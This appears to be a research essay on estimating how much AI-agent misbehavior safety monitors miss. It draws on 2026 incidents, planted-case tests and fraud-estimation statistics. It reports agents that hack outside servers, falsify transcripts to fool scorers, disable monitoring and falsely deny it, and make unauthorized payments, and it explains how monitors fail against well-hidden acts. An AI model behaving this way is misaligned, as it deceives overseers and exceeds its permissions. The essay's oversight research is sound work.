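Other leading developers report a similar trend. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised concerns like OpenAI's, particularly about its powerful Mythos class, in the system cards for its recent models, including Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, but describes the model's chain of thought as legible, informative and "free of spontaneous obfuscation".

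Google, like OpenAI, reports that its model has become harder to monitor but that it hasn't seen the model hide things on its own initiative. Each of the three companies uses its own tests, so nobody can rank their models from these statements. Outsiders also can't check most of the results, because they rarely have access to the models' raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman found that none of the companies reports all five indicators they recommend.

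### Models that could report themselves

A model that wanted people to oversee it could report its own misbehavior, not just avoid hiding it. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether models do this by giving four of them (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6) a tool for opening a channel to a monitor and describing what they had done wrong.

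Golchin and Wetter tempted the models with three kinds of tasks, using 50 cases of each. Some math and science questions came with a hint that could sway the answer, and others came with what looked like a leaked answer. The third kind asked for personal advice and gave the model information about the user, such as their age, that could bias its recommendation. GPT-5 read each whole session and judged whether the model had misbehaved and how seriously.

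When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% as many cases as the judge thought they should. This rose to about 87% when the instructions required them to use the monitoring tools at least once, and to 147% when their evaluation depended on using the tools. A figure above 100% means the models also filed reports the judge considered unnecessary. The additional reports were about minor matters. Golchin and Wetter found almost no reports of medium severity and none of high severity.

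The zero in the last result seems to reflect how the models labeled their reports, rather than silence about every serious case. For example, Golchin and Wetter describe a high-severity case that DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported as minor. If the labels explain the zero, it is evidence that the models play down serious misbehavior, which would still be a problem for anyone who reads the most urgent reports first.

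The models could also choose who received the report. Most chose an AI monitor over a human one. When the options were an AI monitor and junior, senior and lead human reviewers, the models mostly chose the AI or the junior reviewer and almost never the lead. The tools' descriptions were identical except for the monitors' names, so Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models prefer whichever monitor they perceive as least strict. The models may instead have considered the matter minor and taken it to a junior person, as most office workers would.

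Some models also turned monitoring off. In a version where the first attempts to use a tool failed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro turned it off in 47% of runs in one setup, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 20% to 24%. The other two models almost never did. But the instructions rewarded any use of the tools, including turning a monitor off.

The study shows that developers can't rely on these models to report their own misbehavior, but it provides much less evidence about whether the models hide it. A model that doesn't report misbehavior hasn't necessarily concealed it, and may not recognize that tailoring financial advice to someone's age counts as misbehavior. More importantly, the study includes only misbehavior that the judge could detect from the session, so it excludes any case that a model successfully hid from that judge.

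### Who found the incidents of 2026

Incidents outside designed tests are further evidence of what models are inclined to do. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set up a page to disclose cases of misbehaving agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counted 19 cases there by October 16, most of them from May or June. A few days later, OpenAI described two more, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. Another case became public only because outsiders wrote about it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

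The table lists the cases with the most public detail, starting with those that outsiders found or exposed.

| Case | Who found it, and when | Was a monitor running? | Reported concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Hugging Face by July 16; OpenAI linked it to its agents on July 20 | No chain-of-thought monitor | Yes, mostly from an automated scorer |
| Edits to a German wiki, from mid-May | Outside researchers published it; OpenAI had known for weeks | Unknown | None |
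| Government website with hospital data, June | OpenAI, in August or September | An automated grader, which didn't flag it consistently | None |
| Payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet, June 26 | OpenAI, in September | Unknown | None |
| False reports by an AI grader, October 6 | OpenAI, within ten days | Unknown | Yes, the reports themselves |
| Two cases of weakened monitoring, October | OpenAI, by October 20 | Yes, until agents weakened it | One agent denied it |

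Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, and announced on July 16 that it had suffered a security incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On July 19 a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. Investigators connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, nine days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

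Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls OpenAI's monitoring systems inadequate. That is a fair description of the company's monitoring as a whole, but its chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on these tests. If they would have raised the alarm in time, as OpenAI believes, the miss was a gap in coverage, not a successful evasion.

People missed signs too. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know what the message board meant. They had the affected service rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. By July 8, agents had set up a new board.

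METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that tried to conceal their behavior, mainly from an automated scorer. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to cheat. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers, so they worked on falsifying them. As far as the investigators could tell, the scorer made no such check.

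Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the falsified entries were all small trials that a reader could easily notice. The investigators saw no successful change to the original records behind the transcripts. They searched for attempts to deceive people and found few. A typical example of the most serious attempts was a malicious code change with a misleading description.

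The same agents were therefore sophisticated in hiding from the scorer, the check they expected, but naive in discussing the whole effort openly in their reasoning. Their openness is not very reassuring, because OpenAI has now announced that it monitors reasoning almost everywhere, and future agents may expect that check and hide from it too.

The investigation also had limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and some of the activity was missing from their data. The investigators could most easily find an intention to deceive people when the agent under investigation had written it down.

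In one of the June cases, an internal OpenAI model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Forlini reports that OpenAI didn't name the website. The model's reasoning contained repeated questions about whether its actions were ethical. An AI grader marked some of the responses correct, so training may have rewarded the behavior.

In the cryptocurrency case, a model related to GPT-5.6 Sol found a wallet its testers hadn't given it and used it to make a payment. It also questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". A monitor that read this reasoning would have found ample evidence of misbehavior. In a third June case, which OpenAI rated critical, as it did the hospital case, a model that was supposed to look up public data went on to access and change live systems.

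The October cases look more like evasion because the agents interfered with the monitoring itself. Radar Digital's *OpenAI agents disable internal safety mechanisms* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra disabled alerts and removed a safety monitor during coding tasks. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents had taken routine instructions as permission, and one later falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI thinks this could be harmless over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation. An agent can remove a monitor because it blocks a task, without trying to escape notice. The denial is harder to explain innocently, although models also make false statements about their work by mistake.

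### Cases that don't reach the list

OpenAI took about two or three months to find the June cases, but at most about three weeks to find the October ones. In between, it extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which may explain the shorter delay. But the list can include only those recent cases that OpenAI found quickly, since an October case that takes three months to find won't appear until January.

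The open reasoning in the June cases would be stronger evidence that misbehavior leaves readable traces if it were clear that OpenAI had found the cases without searching the agents' reasoning. After the break-in, the company reviewed past reasoning with improved monitors, and it may well have found some of the cases that way. Such a search is much better at finding agents that wrote down their doubts than agents that didn't.

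OpenAI also leaves out some cases it knows about. In the German wiki case, agents made more than 15,000 edits to a coding forum. Engadget reports that OpenAI did not disclose this because it resembled incidents it had already shared. That may be a reasonable way to inform the public about types of misbehavior, but it means the list can't be used to count incidents.

METR's broader list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has similar gaps. It includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 that companies shared anonymously, and leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehavior. A company that looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them will have more entries, so these counts don't show whose models behave worse. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

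## Testing a monitor with planted misbehavior of graded difficulty

A planted test can directly measure a monitor's detection rate, which a list of known incidents leaves out. Testers show the monitor known cases of misbehavior and count how many it flags. If some cases are crude and others well hidden, they can calculate a separate rate for each level of sophistication.

### Covert tests at airports

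Since the 1970s, government testers have tried to carry fake weapons and bombs through American airport checkpoints. In a June 2000 report, the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies, noted that screeners had missed 13% of the test objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987. It also found that screeners did significantly worse as the tests came closer to what a terrorist might try, a drop that an average over easy and realistic tests would have hidden.

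ABC News reported in 2015 that screeners had stopped undercover testers in only 3 of 70 attempts. With so few attempts, the true detection rate could have been anywhere from about 1% to 12%. Two years later, it reported that screeners were still failing around 80% of the time. The government keeps the details secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the failure rate fell because the screeners got better or because the tests got easier.

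The 2015 result also doesn't show that screeners miss 95% of all weapons, because the testers set out to beat the checkpoint, whereas many travelers caught with a gun say they forgot it was in their bag. The published figure also leaves out how often screeners stopped harmless passengers, which matters because a checkpoint that searched everyone by hand would catch far more weapons. Covert tests are hard to keep secret, too. In 2007 a congressional committee held a hearing on whether officials had tipped off airport staff about covert tests the year before.

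### Building the curve

Testers who want to test an AI monitor at several levels of sophistication first have to define those levels by observable features. If they called a case sophisticated because the monitor missed it, detection would fall with sophistication by definition. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* suggests some usable features. In 25 of its incidents, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs.

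The testers then fix the false-alarm rate, since a monitor that flags everything would catch every planted act. They run the monitor on harmless work, set its threshold so that it flags, say, one transcript in 1,000, and keep that threshold for the whole test. Finally, they plant the same acts at every difficulty level and change only how well the agent hides them. If the crude cases were deleted files and the well-hidden ones were leaked data, a difference in detection could be due to the type of act rather than how well it was hidden.

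The table shows made-up results for 60 planted cases at each level.

| Level | What the agent does about its misbehavior | Caught | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mentions it openly | 60 | 100% | 94–100% |
| 1 | Leaves it out of its report | 54 | 90% | 80–95% |
| 2 | Gives a false account that a careful reader would see through | 36 | 60% | 47–71% |
| 3 | Gives a false account that could fool a careful reader | 12 | 20% | 12–32% |

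In these results, the detection rate falls steeply as the level increases, and this fall is the selection effect. A flat or rising detection rate would count against the effect. People who expect capable deception to leave readable traces would predict a rising rate.

A monitor that detects misbehavior at the same rate across all difficulty levels may be equally poor at every level. Astra's deliberately wrong answers about dangerous knowledge nearly always got past the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring, whether or not OpenAI had told the model to hide. Teaching the monitor what this misbehavior looks like would address that failure, but it wouldn't necessarily help against an agent that hides well.

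The overall detection rate in the table is 67.5%, but it depends on how many cases the testers planted at each level. The same monitor would catch about 95% if they had planted 210 cases at level 0 and 10 at each of the others. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish the share of harmful behavior that evades their monitors. A developer could lower that share by planting easier cases, so a rate for each level would be more informative.

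### How many cases are enough

A monitor that catches 60 out of 60 cases may still have a miss rate of about 5%, because a monitor with that miss rate would have about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching all 60. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 cases, all of them caught.

When Anthropic searched past transcripts for incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, it knew of only four. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. But a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four known ones one time in 16. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them is weak evidence that the search would catch other kinds of incidents.

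The labels used to score a monitor can also be wrong. In one of OpenAI's tests, a monitor had to detect whether an agent got the user's approval before acting. When staff read the cases that the monitor had apparently missed, they found that most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader about what had happened, not hidden misbehavior.

Tests should also cover the whole system that a company relies on, including the step that decides whether to alert a person. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to correct the report to make clear that it had tried to defeat only one key component of the monitoring system.

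### From alerts to acts

A company that knows the detection rate for each level can correct its alert count. Suppose the monitor in the table catches 120 real acts of misbehavior in a month, and staff sort them by level.

| Level | Caught | Detection rate | Estimated acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| 1 | 27 | 90% | 30 |
| 2 | 9 | 60% | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 20% | 20 |
| **All** | **120** | | **145** |

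The correction adds only 25 acts to the total, but it raises the share at level 3 from 3% to 14%. It is also least certain at that level. With four acts caught, a detection rate between 12% and 32% implies that between 13 and 33 occurred, and that range ignores the role of chance in how many were caught. Correcting the count is even harder at a level where the monitor catches nothing. If a monitor detects 5% of the best-hidden acts, 58 could happen and the company would still have a 5% chance of seeing none.

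False alarms need a correction too. If a monitor flags F of N tasks, with a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate a, the number of tasks with real misbehavior is about

**(F − aN) ÷ (d − a)**

### 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra

OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 coding tasks taken from its employees' past work with Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last step, had each model produce a new final turn, and used another AI model to simulate any tool responses. A monitor then rated each result for misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring or deleting stored data without asking.

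Sol received 73 flags at level 3 (0.135% of tasks), and Astra received 34 (0.063%). Neither received a flag at level 4, which is for acts that form part of a broader misaligned plan. According to OpenAI, only false alarms and synthetic cases made to check the monitor have ever triggered level 4, so the company already tests the monitor with some planted cases.

OpenAI judged misbehavior in this simulation by reading the models' chains of thought. It may also have read their actions, as its regular monitor does. Either way, the comparison relied on the models' reasoning, and Astra's reveals less than Sol's, according to OpenAI's tests.

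If the two models misbehaved equally often and there were no false alarms, the monitor's detection rate for Astra was 47% (34/73) of its rate for Sol. If the monitor detected 80% of Sol's serious acts, Sol would have committed about 91. The table shows what Astra's 34 flags would imply in that case.

| Astra's detection rate | Astra's serious acts | Compared with Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 43 | 53% fewer |
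| 60% | 57 | 38% fewer |
| 37% | 91 | The same |
| 20% | 170 | 86% more |

Because these counts are small, the true ratio of Astra's flags to Sol's could be anywhere from about 31% to 70%. At 70%, Astra's detection rate would only need to fall from 80% to 56% for the two models to be misbehaving equally often.

False alarms have the opposite effect. A false-alarm rate of 0.05% would produce about 27 false flags for each model, leaving 46 real catches for Sol and 7 for Astra. Astra's detection rate would then have to be about 15% of Sol's for the two models to have misbehaved equally often.

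### Better conduct or poorer detection

The most direct way to answer the question would be to plant serious misbehavior by each model in the same kind of coding task, at several levels of concealment, and measure how often the monitor OpenAI used catches each model. OpenAI's published monitorability scores can't replace these detection rates because they combine detection with false alarms and come from different tasks.

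An easier check would be to judge the same 54,218 tasks with a monitor that reads only actions. In OpenAI's tests, such a monitor generally did better on Astra than on Sol. If Astra still got about half as many serious flags as Sol, poorer detection probably wouldn't explain the gap. If the gap disappeared, the original result would seem to come from Astra's less revealing reasoning. This check should work for conspicuous actions, such as deleting data or disabling a monitor, but not for work that a model deliberately does badly.

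Some results already suggest that Astra behaves better than Sol. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard cybersecurity problems and planted a tempting but forbidden target nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none. In another test, the models met barriers such as a denied request for access, and Sol tried to get around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In simulated office work without extra safety instructions, harmful outcomes such as unauthorized payments and leaked data occurred in 18.8% of Sol's runs and 3.4% of Astra's.

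Attacks, workarounds and payments are visible in a model's actions, so a less revealing chain of thought can't easily explain these gaps. The lesser flags in the coding simulation also don't fit a monitor that had become half as good at catching everything, because flags at levels 1 and 2 fell by only 30%, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, and flags for searching for credentials rose. But detection could have dropped more for serious acts than for minor ones. Astra probably behaves better than Sol in tests like these, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether its serious misbehavior in coding fell by a fifth, by half or by more than half.

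### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments, that Gray Swan runs each variant five times, and that cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using.

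| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Neither the tracker's overview nor Faisal's article explains how Gray Swan decides that an agent cheated, so it is unclear how much these rates depend on detection. If software checks whether the file is gone, what the agent wrote doesn't affect the result. But if an AI model reads the transcript for signs of intent, an agent with uninformative reasoning could get a better score for the same conduct.

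Poorer detection can't plausibly explain the largest gaps. For GPT-6.2 Astra to cheat as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gray Swan would have to miss almost 99% of Astra's cheating even if it caught all of Gemini's. The gaps near the top of the ranking are less certain. Astra would match Claude Fable 5.2 if Gray Swan detected Astra's cheating a fifth as often as Fable's, and the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking also uses a later version of Astra than OpenAI's system card does, so its reasoning may be easier or harder to monitor.

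### Testers plant what they can imagine

A detection curve covers only the kinds of misbehavior that testers thought of. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how this problem can arise. AISI used a language model to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests and estimated this monitor's miss rate on examples that people had found by hand. If a form of cheating escapes both the people and the monitor, it won't be among those examples, and the estimated miss rate will be too low. AISI therefore treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. It found that every model it analyzed attempted to cheat, often without mentioning the cheating in its reasoning.

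Estimates of cheating on a single benchmark can differ by a factor of about 50. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, compared audits of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The American standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs. Kouremetis audited each of 1,518 runs by 22 models and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs when models had no instruction against it. About 41.5% of runs succeeded, so this is roughly 15% of all runs.

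The two audits covered different models, so the models in the later audit may really have cheated more often. NIST had also warned against treating its cheating figures as absolute claims about any model's behavior, because they showed only what its current tool had detected.

Kouremetis also found that instructions can change how models cheat. With the strictest warning, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web toward probing the test's infrastructure. If a company had measured its monitor only on web searches, its detection rate would be out of date after it added the warning.

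Researchers can avoid relying on a judge by planting opportunities to misbehave instead of the misbehavior itself. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to coding tasks, and software automatically detects when an agent takes one. This provides reliable labels for testing any monitor that reads the same runs, and the agents choose how openly to cheat. But the software detects only the planted shortcuts, so an agent that finds another one may be labeled honest.

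Companies can make their tests less predictable by having one team write the cases and another build the monitor, and by adding every real incident the monitor missed. They can also let a capable model devise its own concealment, as OpenAI did when it told Astra to sabotage copies of the company's internal services. Astra was much better than Sol at evading a monitor that read only the models' reasoning, particularly when OpenAI gave Astra step-by-step instructions for the sabotage. That suggests a test should vary how much planning the misbehavior requires as well as how well the agent hides it.

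### Models that notice the test

An AI model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. After OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes stated suspicion an unlikely explanation for Astra's lower count, but it doesn't rule out suspicion that the model didn't write down.

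AISI ran into the same problem when it investigated an incident in one of its cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took what AISI's *Incident Report* calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, describes replays of the scenario with several Claude models. Newer models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

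The newer models may be better behaved or better at recognizing a test. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two models each attack in 20% of runs when they believe the situation is real and 2% when they suspect a test. An older model that suspects a test half the time attacks in 11% of runs, while a newer one that suspects a test 90% of the time attacks in about 4%. The newer model looks almost three times as safe, although both would behave identically in real use.

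Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, because an attack on an imaginary target seems harmless. In the four incidents Anthropic found, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. AISI checked this explanation in its replay by telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate didn't fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. So a belief that nothing was real probably doesn't explain all of its attacks.

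AISI could separate better conduct from better test recognition by making the scenario more realistic until older and newer models suspect a test equally often, then comparing their attack rates. Comparing only the runs in which a model doesn't mention a test is easier, but this would fail if a model had learned to keep such suspicions out of its reasoning.

The monitor is usually an AI model too, and it might flag planted cases because they look artificial. Testers can check for this by building harmless transcripts in the same way and mixing them in. If the monitor flags many of those, it is partly reacting to how the transcripts were made. Testers can also ask another model to pick the real transcript from a pair, as OpenAI did with its coding simulation. That model picked Astra's simulated transcript as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

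## Estimating what a monitor missed in real use

Planted tests measure how often a monitor catches acts that testers devised. In real use, nobody knows how many acts took place or how well the agents hid them, so investigators must estimate the number missed from other evidence. *Approaches for Estimating Noncompliance* (1999) describes three ways to estimate violations of tax and other laws: close study of a small sample, statistical models that allow for imperfect detection, and comparison of separate datasets. Investigators can also use later discoveries or the overlap between what two detectors catch. Most of these methods extrapolate from misbehavior that somebody found, so skilled evasion can defeat them.

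### Cases that come to light later

A look-back detection rate is the share of cases proved without the monitor's help, for instance through complaints or confessions, that the monitor had flagged when it reviewed them. If it had flagged 30 of 40 such cases, the rate is 75%, and 300 catches imply about 400 acts. The secret foreign accounts that American taxpayers later disclosed gave such a rate for tax auditors.

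OpenAI has reported a similar result for its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company's monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs over five months and flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, a look-back rate of 100%. How strong this evidence is depends on the number of reports. If there were only ten, a monitor that misses a quarter of such cases would still have a 6% chance of flagging them all.

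Employees also report only what they notice, and an act that evades the monitor may well escape their notice too. Suppose the made-up monitor catches 90% of naive acts and 10% of sophisticated ones, while people independently prove 20% of the naive acts and 2% of the sophisticated ones.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive acts | 900 | 700 |
| Sophisticated acts | 100 | 300 |
| Acts that people later prove | 182 | 146 |
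| Of those, acts the monitor had flagged | 162 | 127 |
| **Look-back detection rate** | **89%** | **87%** |
| **True detection rate** | **82%** | **66%** |

The monitor's true detection rate falls by 16 percentage points, but its look-back rate barely changes. A separate look-back rate for sophisticated acts would be more accurate, but people prove only two such acts in the first year and six in the second.

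The proof also has to be independent of the monitor. If an alert prompted the investigation that proved a case, counting that case makes the monitor look better than it is.

### Arthur Andersen's former clients

When few cases come to light on their own, researchers can look for an event that made people search harder. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American public companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, all its clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors had reason to suspect these companies.

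Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody had expected the extra scrutiny, so it couldn't have deterred these frauds. The researchers then made two assumptions: that Andersen's clients had been as likely to commit fraud as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud among them. If both hold, the normal detection rate is

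**share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught**

The table covers companies with more than $750 million in assets. Its counts are calculated from the totals and ratios that Dyck and colleagues report.

| Type of case | Former Andersen clients caught (of 353) | Other companies caught (of 2,404) | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
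| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| Enforcement by the securities regulator | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

New auditors were most likely to find cases of the first two types, so Dyck and colleagues combined those two to get their best estimate, a 33% detection rate (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). They calculate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. They use "fraud" loosely, because the companies settled the lawsuits before any court ruled on intent.

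Good evidence supports the first assumption. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients looked no more prone to fraud than other companies on eight measures. Between 2004 and 2006, once the extra scrutiny had presumably faded, the two groups again had similar rates of detected misconduct.

The second assumption is probably false, as Dyck and colleagues acknowledge. If the scrutiny exposed only 60% of the fraud among Andersen's clients, the normal detection rate was 20%, not 33%. They therefore treat their 33% estimate as an upper bound. A fraud hidden well enough to escape new auditors, suspicious investors and the press would appear in neither column of the table.

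An AI developer could do a cleaner version of this experiment by randomly choosing which runs get extra scrutiny. The developer would then not have to assume that the two groups misbehaved equally often, but would still have to assume that the extra scrutiny found all the misbehavior in the runs it covered.

### Close reading of a random sample

A developer can apply that extra scrutiny to a random sample of the runs its monitor did not flag. The reviewers need more time, skill or information than the monitor had. The calculation is

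**missed acts ≈ unflagged runs × share of sampled runs with misbehavior**

Suppose a monitor correctly flags 500 acts of misbehavior in a million runs. Reviewers read 2,000 of the unflagged runs and find misbehavior in two. That implies about 1,000 missed acts and a detection rate of 33%. But with only two finds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 120 missed acts to 3,600, so the detection rate could be from 12% to 81%. Even if the reviewers had found nothing, the monitor could have missed up to about 1,500 acts.

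Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by reading a larger share of the riskier runs and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The IRS does this in its random audits, which sample high earners at a higher rate. But reviewers still have to read some of the runs that look safe, since an agent that evades the monitor may also make its run look routine.

This method misses sophisticated evasion that the reviewers can't recognize. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) describes a 1976 IRS study that checked for this problem. After the usual random audits, a second set of examiners reviewed some of the returns using information records that the first examiners lacked, and found considerable evasion that the first audits had missed. From this and some smaller studies, the IRS calculated multipliers for scaling up the evasion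 its audits detected, which ranged from 1.0 to 3.28 depending on the type of income or deduction. A multiplier of 3.28 means that the audits found about 30 cents of every dollar evaded. But the second examiners could have missed things too, such as a bank account that appeared in none of their records.

For AI agents, the extra information could include records from the systems the agent used, which reviewers can use to check whether its account of its actions is true. Developers can also mix planted cases into the sample to measure how much the reviewers miss. Outsiders with enough access could do some of the reviewing. Redwood Research says OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts for the Hugging Face investigation. That investigation covered a known incident, though, and a random sample of ordinary work would reveal more about what the monitors usually miss.

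### Two detectors and their overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, releasing them and fishing again. If half of the second catch have tags, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two detectors that check the same runs. If one finds A acts, the other finds B, and C acts are in both catches, then the first detector found C/B of the second one's catch. Taking C/B as the first detector's overall detection rate gives

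**total acts ≈ A × B ÷ C**

The formula requires that people confirm the flagged acts are real and that the detectors are independent, meaning neither is more likely to miss an act that the other missed. Sophisticated evasion breaks the second condition, as a made-up example shows.

| | Acts | Found by detector 1 | Found by detector 2 | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 80 | 60 (75%) | 40 (50%) | 30 |
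| Sophisticated | 100 | 2 (2%) | 10 (10%) | 0.2 |
| **All** | **180** | **62** | **50** | **30.2** |

The estimate is 62 × 50 ÷ 30.2, or about 103 acts, but there were 180. Together, the detectors found about 82 different acts, so the developer would conclude that they had missed 21 when they had missed 98.

The estimate is too low because both detectors are bad at finding the same kind of act. Nearly all the acts they both find are naive, so the overlap mostly reflects how well they find naive acts. Estimating the sophisticated acts separately would work in theory, since 2 × 10 ÷ 0.2 is 100. But with an average overlap of 0.2, the detectors would have no sophisticated acts in common about four times out of five, and the formula would then divide by zero.

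Detectors with opposite strengths cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. If the second detector instead found 10% of the naive acts and 60% of the sophisticated ones, it would find 68 acts, including 7.2 that the first also found, and the estimate would be 586. This pair would catch more misbehavior, about 123 different acts in all, but would give a much worse estimate of the total.

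The estimated total is accurate if one of the detectors finds every kind of act at the same rate. If the second detector found 30% of both kinds, it would find 54 acts, including 18.6 that the first also found, and the estimate would be exactly 180. A random deep review comes closest to meeting this condition, provided the reviewers recognize both kinds equally well.

Detectors that read different things can still miss the same behavior. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a probe that reads activations and a monitor that reads actions on the same recorded tasks, but they did not try to detect statements that are misleading but true. An agent that misled its user with carefully chosen facts might get past both detectors.

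### Differences between examiners

Feinstein's detection-controlled estimation uses differences in how much examiners find to estimate what they missed. It needs records of who examined each case and enough cases per examiner to compare them. In the 1991 study, Feinstein applied it to the IRS's random audits for 1982 and 1985. One equation predicted how much a taxpayer evaded from characteristics such as income, tax rate and type of business. A second predicted what fraction of the evasion the examiner found, with a separate adjustment for each of the 43 examiners who had done at least 15 of the audits in a given year's sample. If an examiner found less evasion than others did among similar taxpayers, the model attributed the difference to the examiner.

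The method's weak point is its reliance on the best examiner. Suppose three examiners each audit 1,000 similar returns and find evasion on 80, 40 and 30 of them, for an average of 50. The table shows three explanations that fit these results equally well.

| Explanation | Returns with evasion, per 1,000 | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| The best examiner finds every case | 80 | 63% |
| The best examiner finds 80% of cases | 100 | 50% |
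| As above, plus 100 returns with evasion that no examiner can find | 200 | 25% |

Researchers can't use differences between examiners to learn about evasion that every examiner misses. They can't even use those differences to determine how good the best examiner is without assuming a particular mathematical form for evasion and detection. In Feinstein's results, the best examiners' detection rate ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the model.

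Feinstein estimated that the average examiner found about half of all evasion, so total evasion was nearly twice what the audits detected. This implied $83.7 billion in unpaid tax for 1987, close to the IRS's estimate of $84.9 billion, which relied largely on the 1976 study. Feinstein took the agreement as support for both methods, and it is some support because the methods are so different. But both depend on what examiners can recognize, so they could agree and still miss the same evasion. For example, Guyton and colleagues found that later random audits rarely detected foreign accounts.

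Feinstein's model also estimated a lower detection rate for overstated deductions than for unreported income. This is a reason for caution, because overstated deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to detect. Feinstein cautioned that the method is better at comparing examiners than at measuring how much they find. One remedy is to give outstanding examiners a set of reference cases and use their results to calibrate everyone else's. *Statistical Analysis of Compliance Using the NRP Data* (Feinstein 2004), a talk at an IRS conference, presented a version of the method that uses a calibration sample.

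The final figure depends heavily on the method. Guyton and colleagues note that auditors found 4% of income unreported between 2006 and 2013, while the official estimate, which corrects for unreported income the auditors missed, was 11%.

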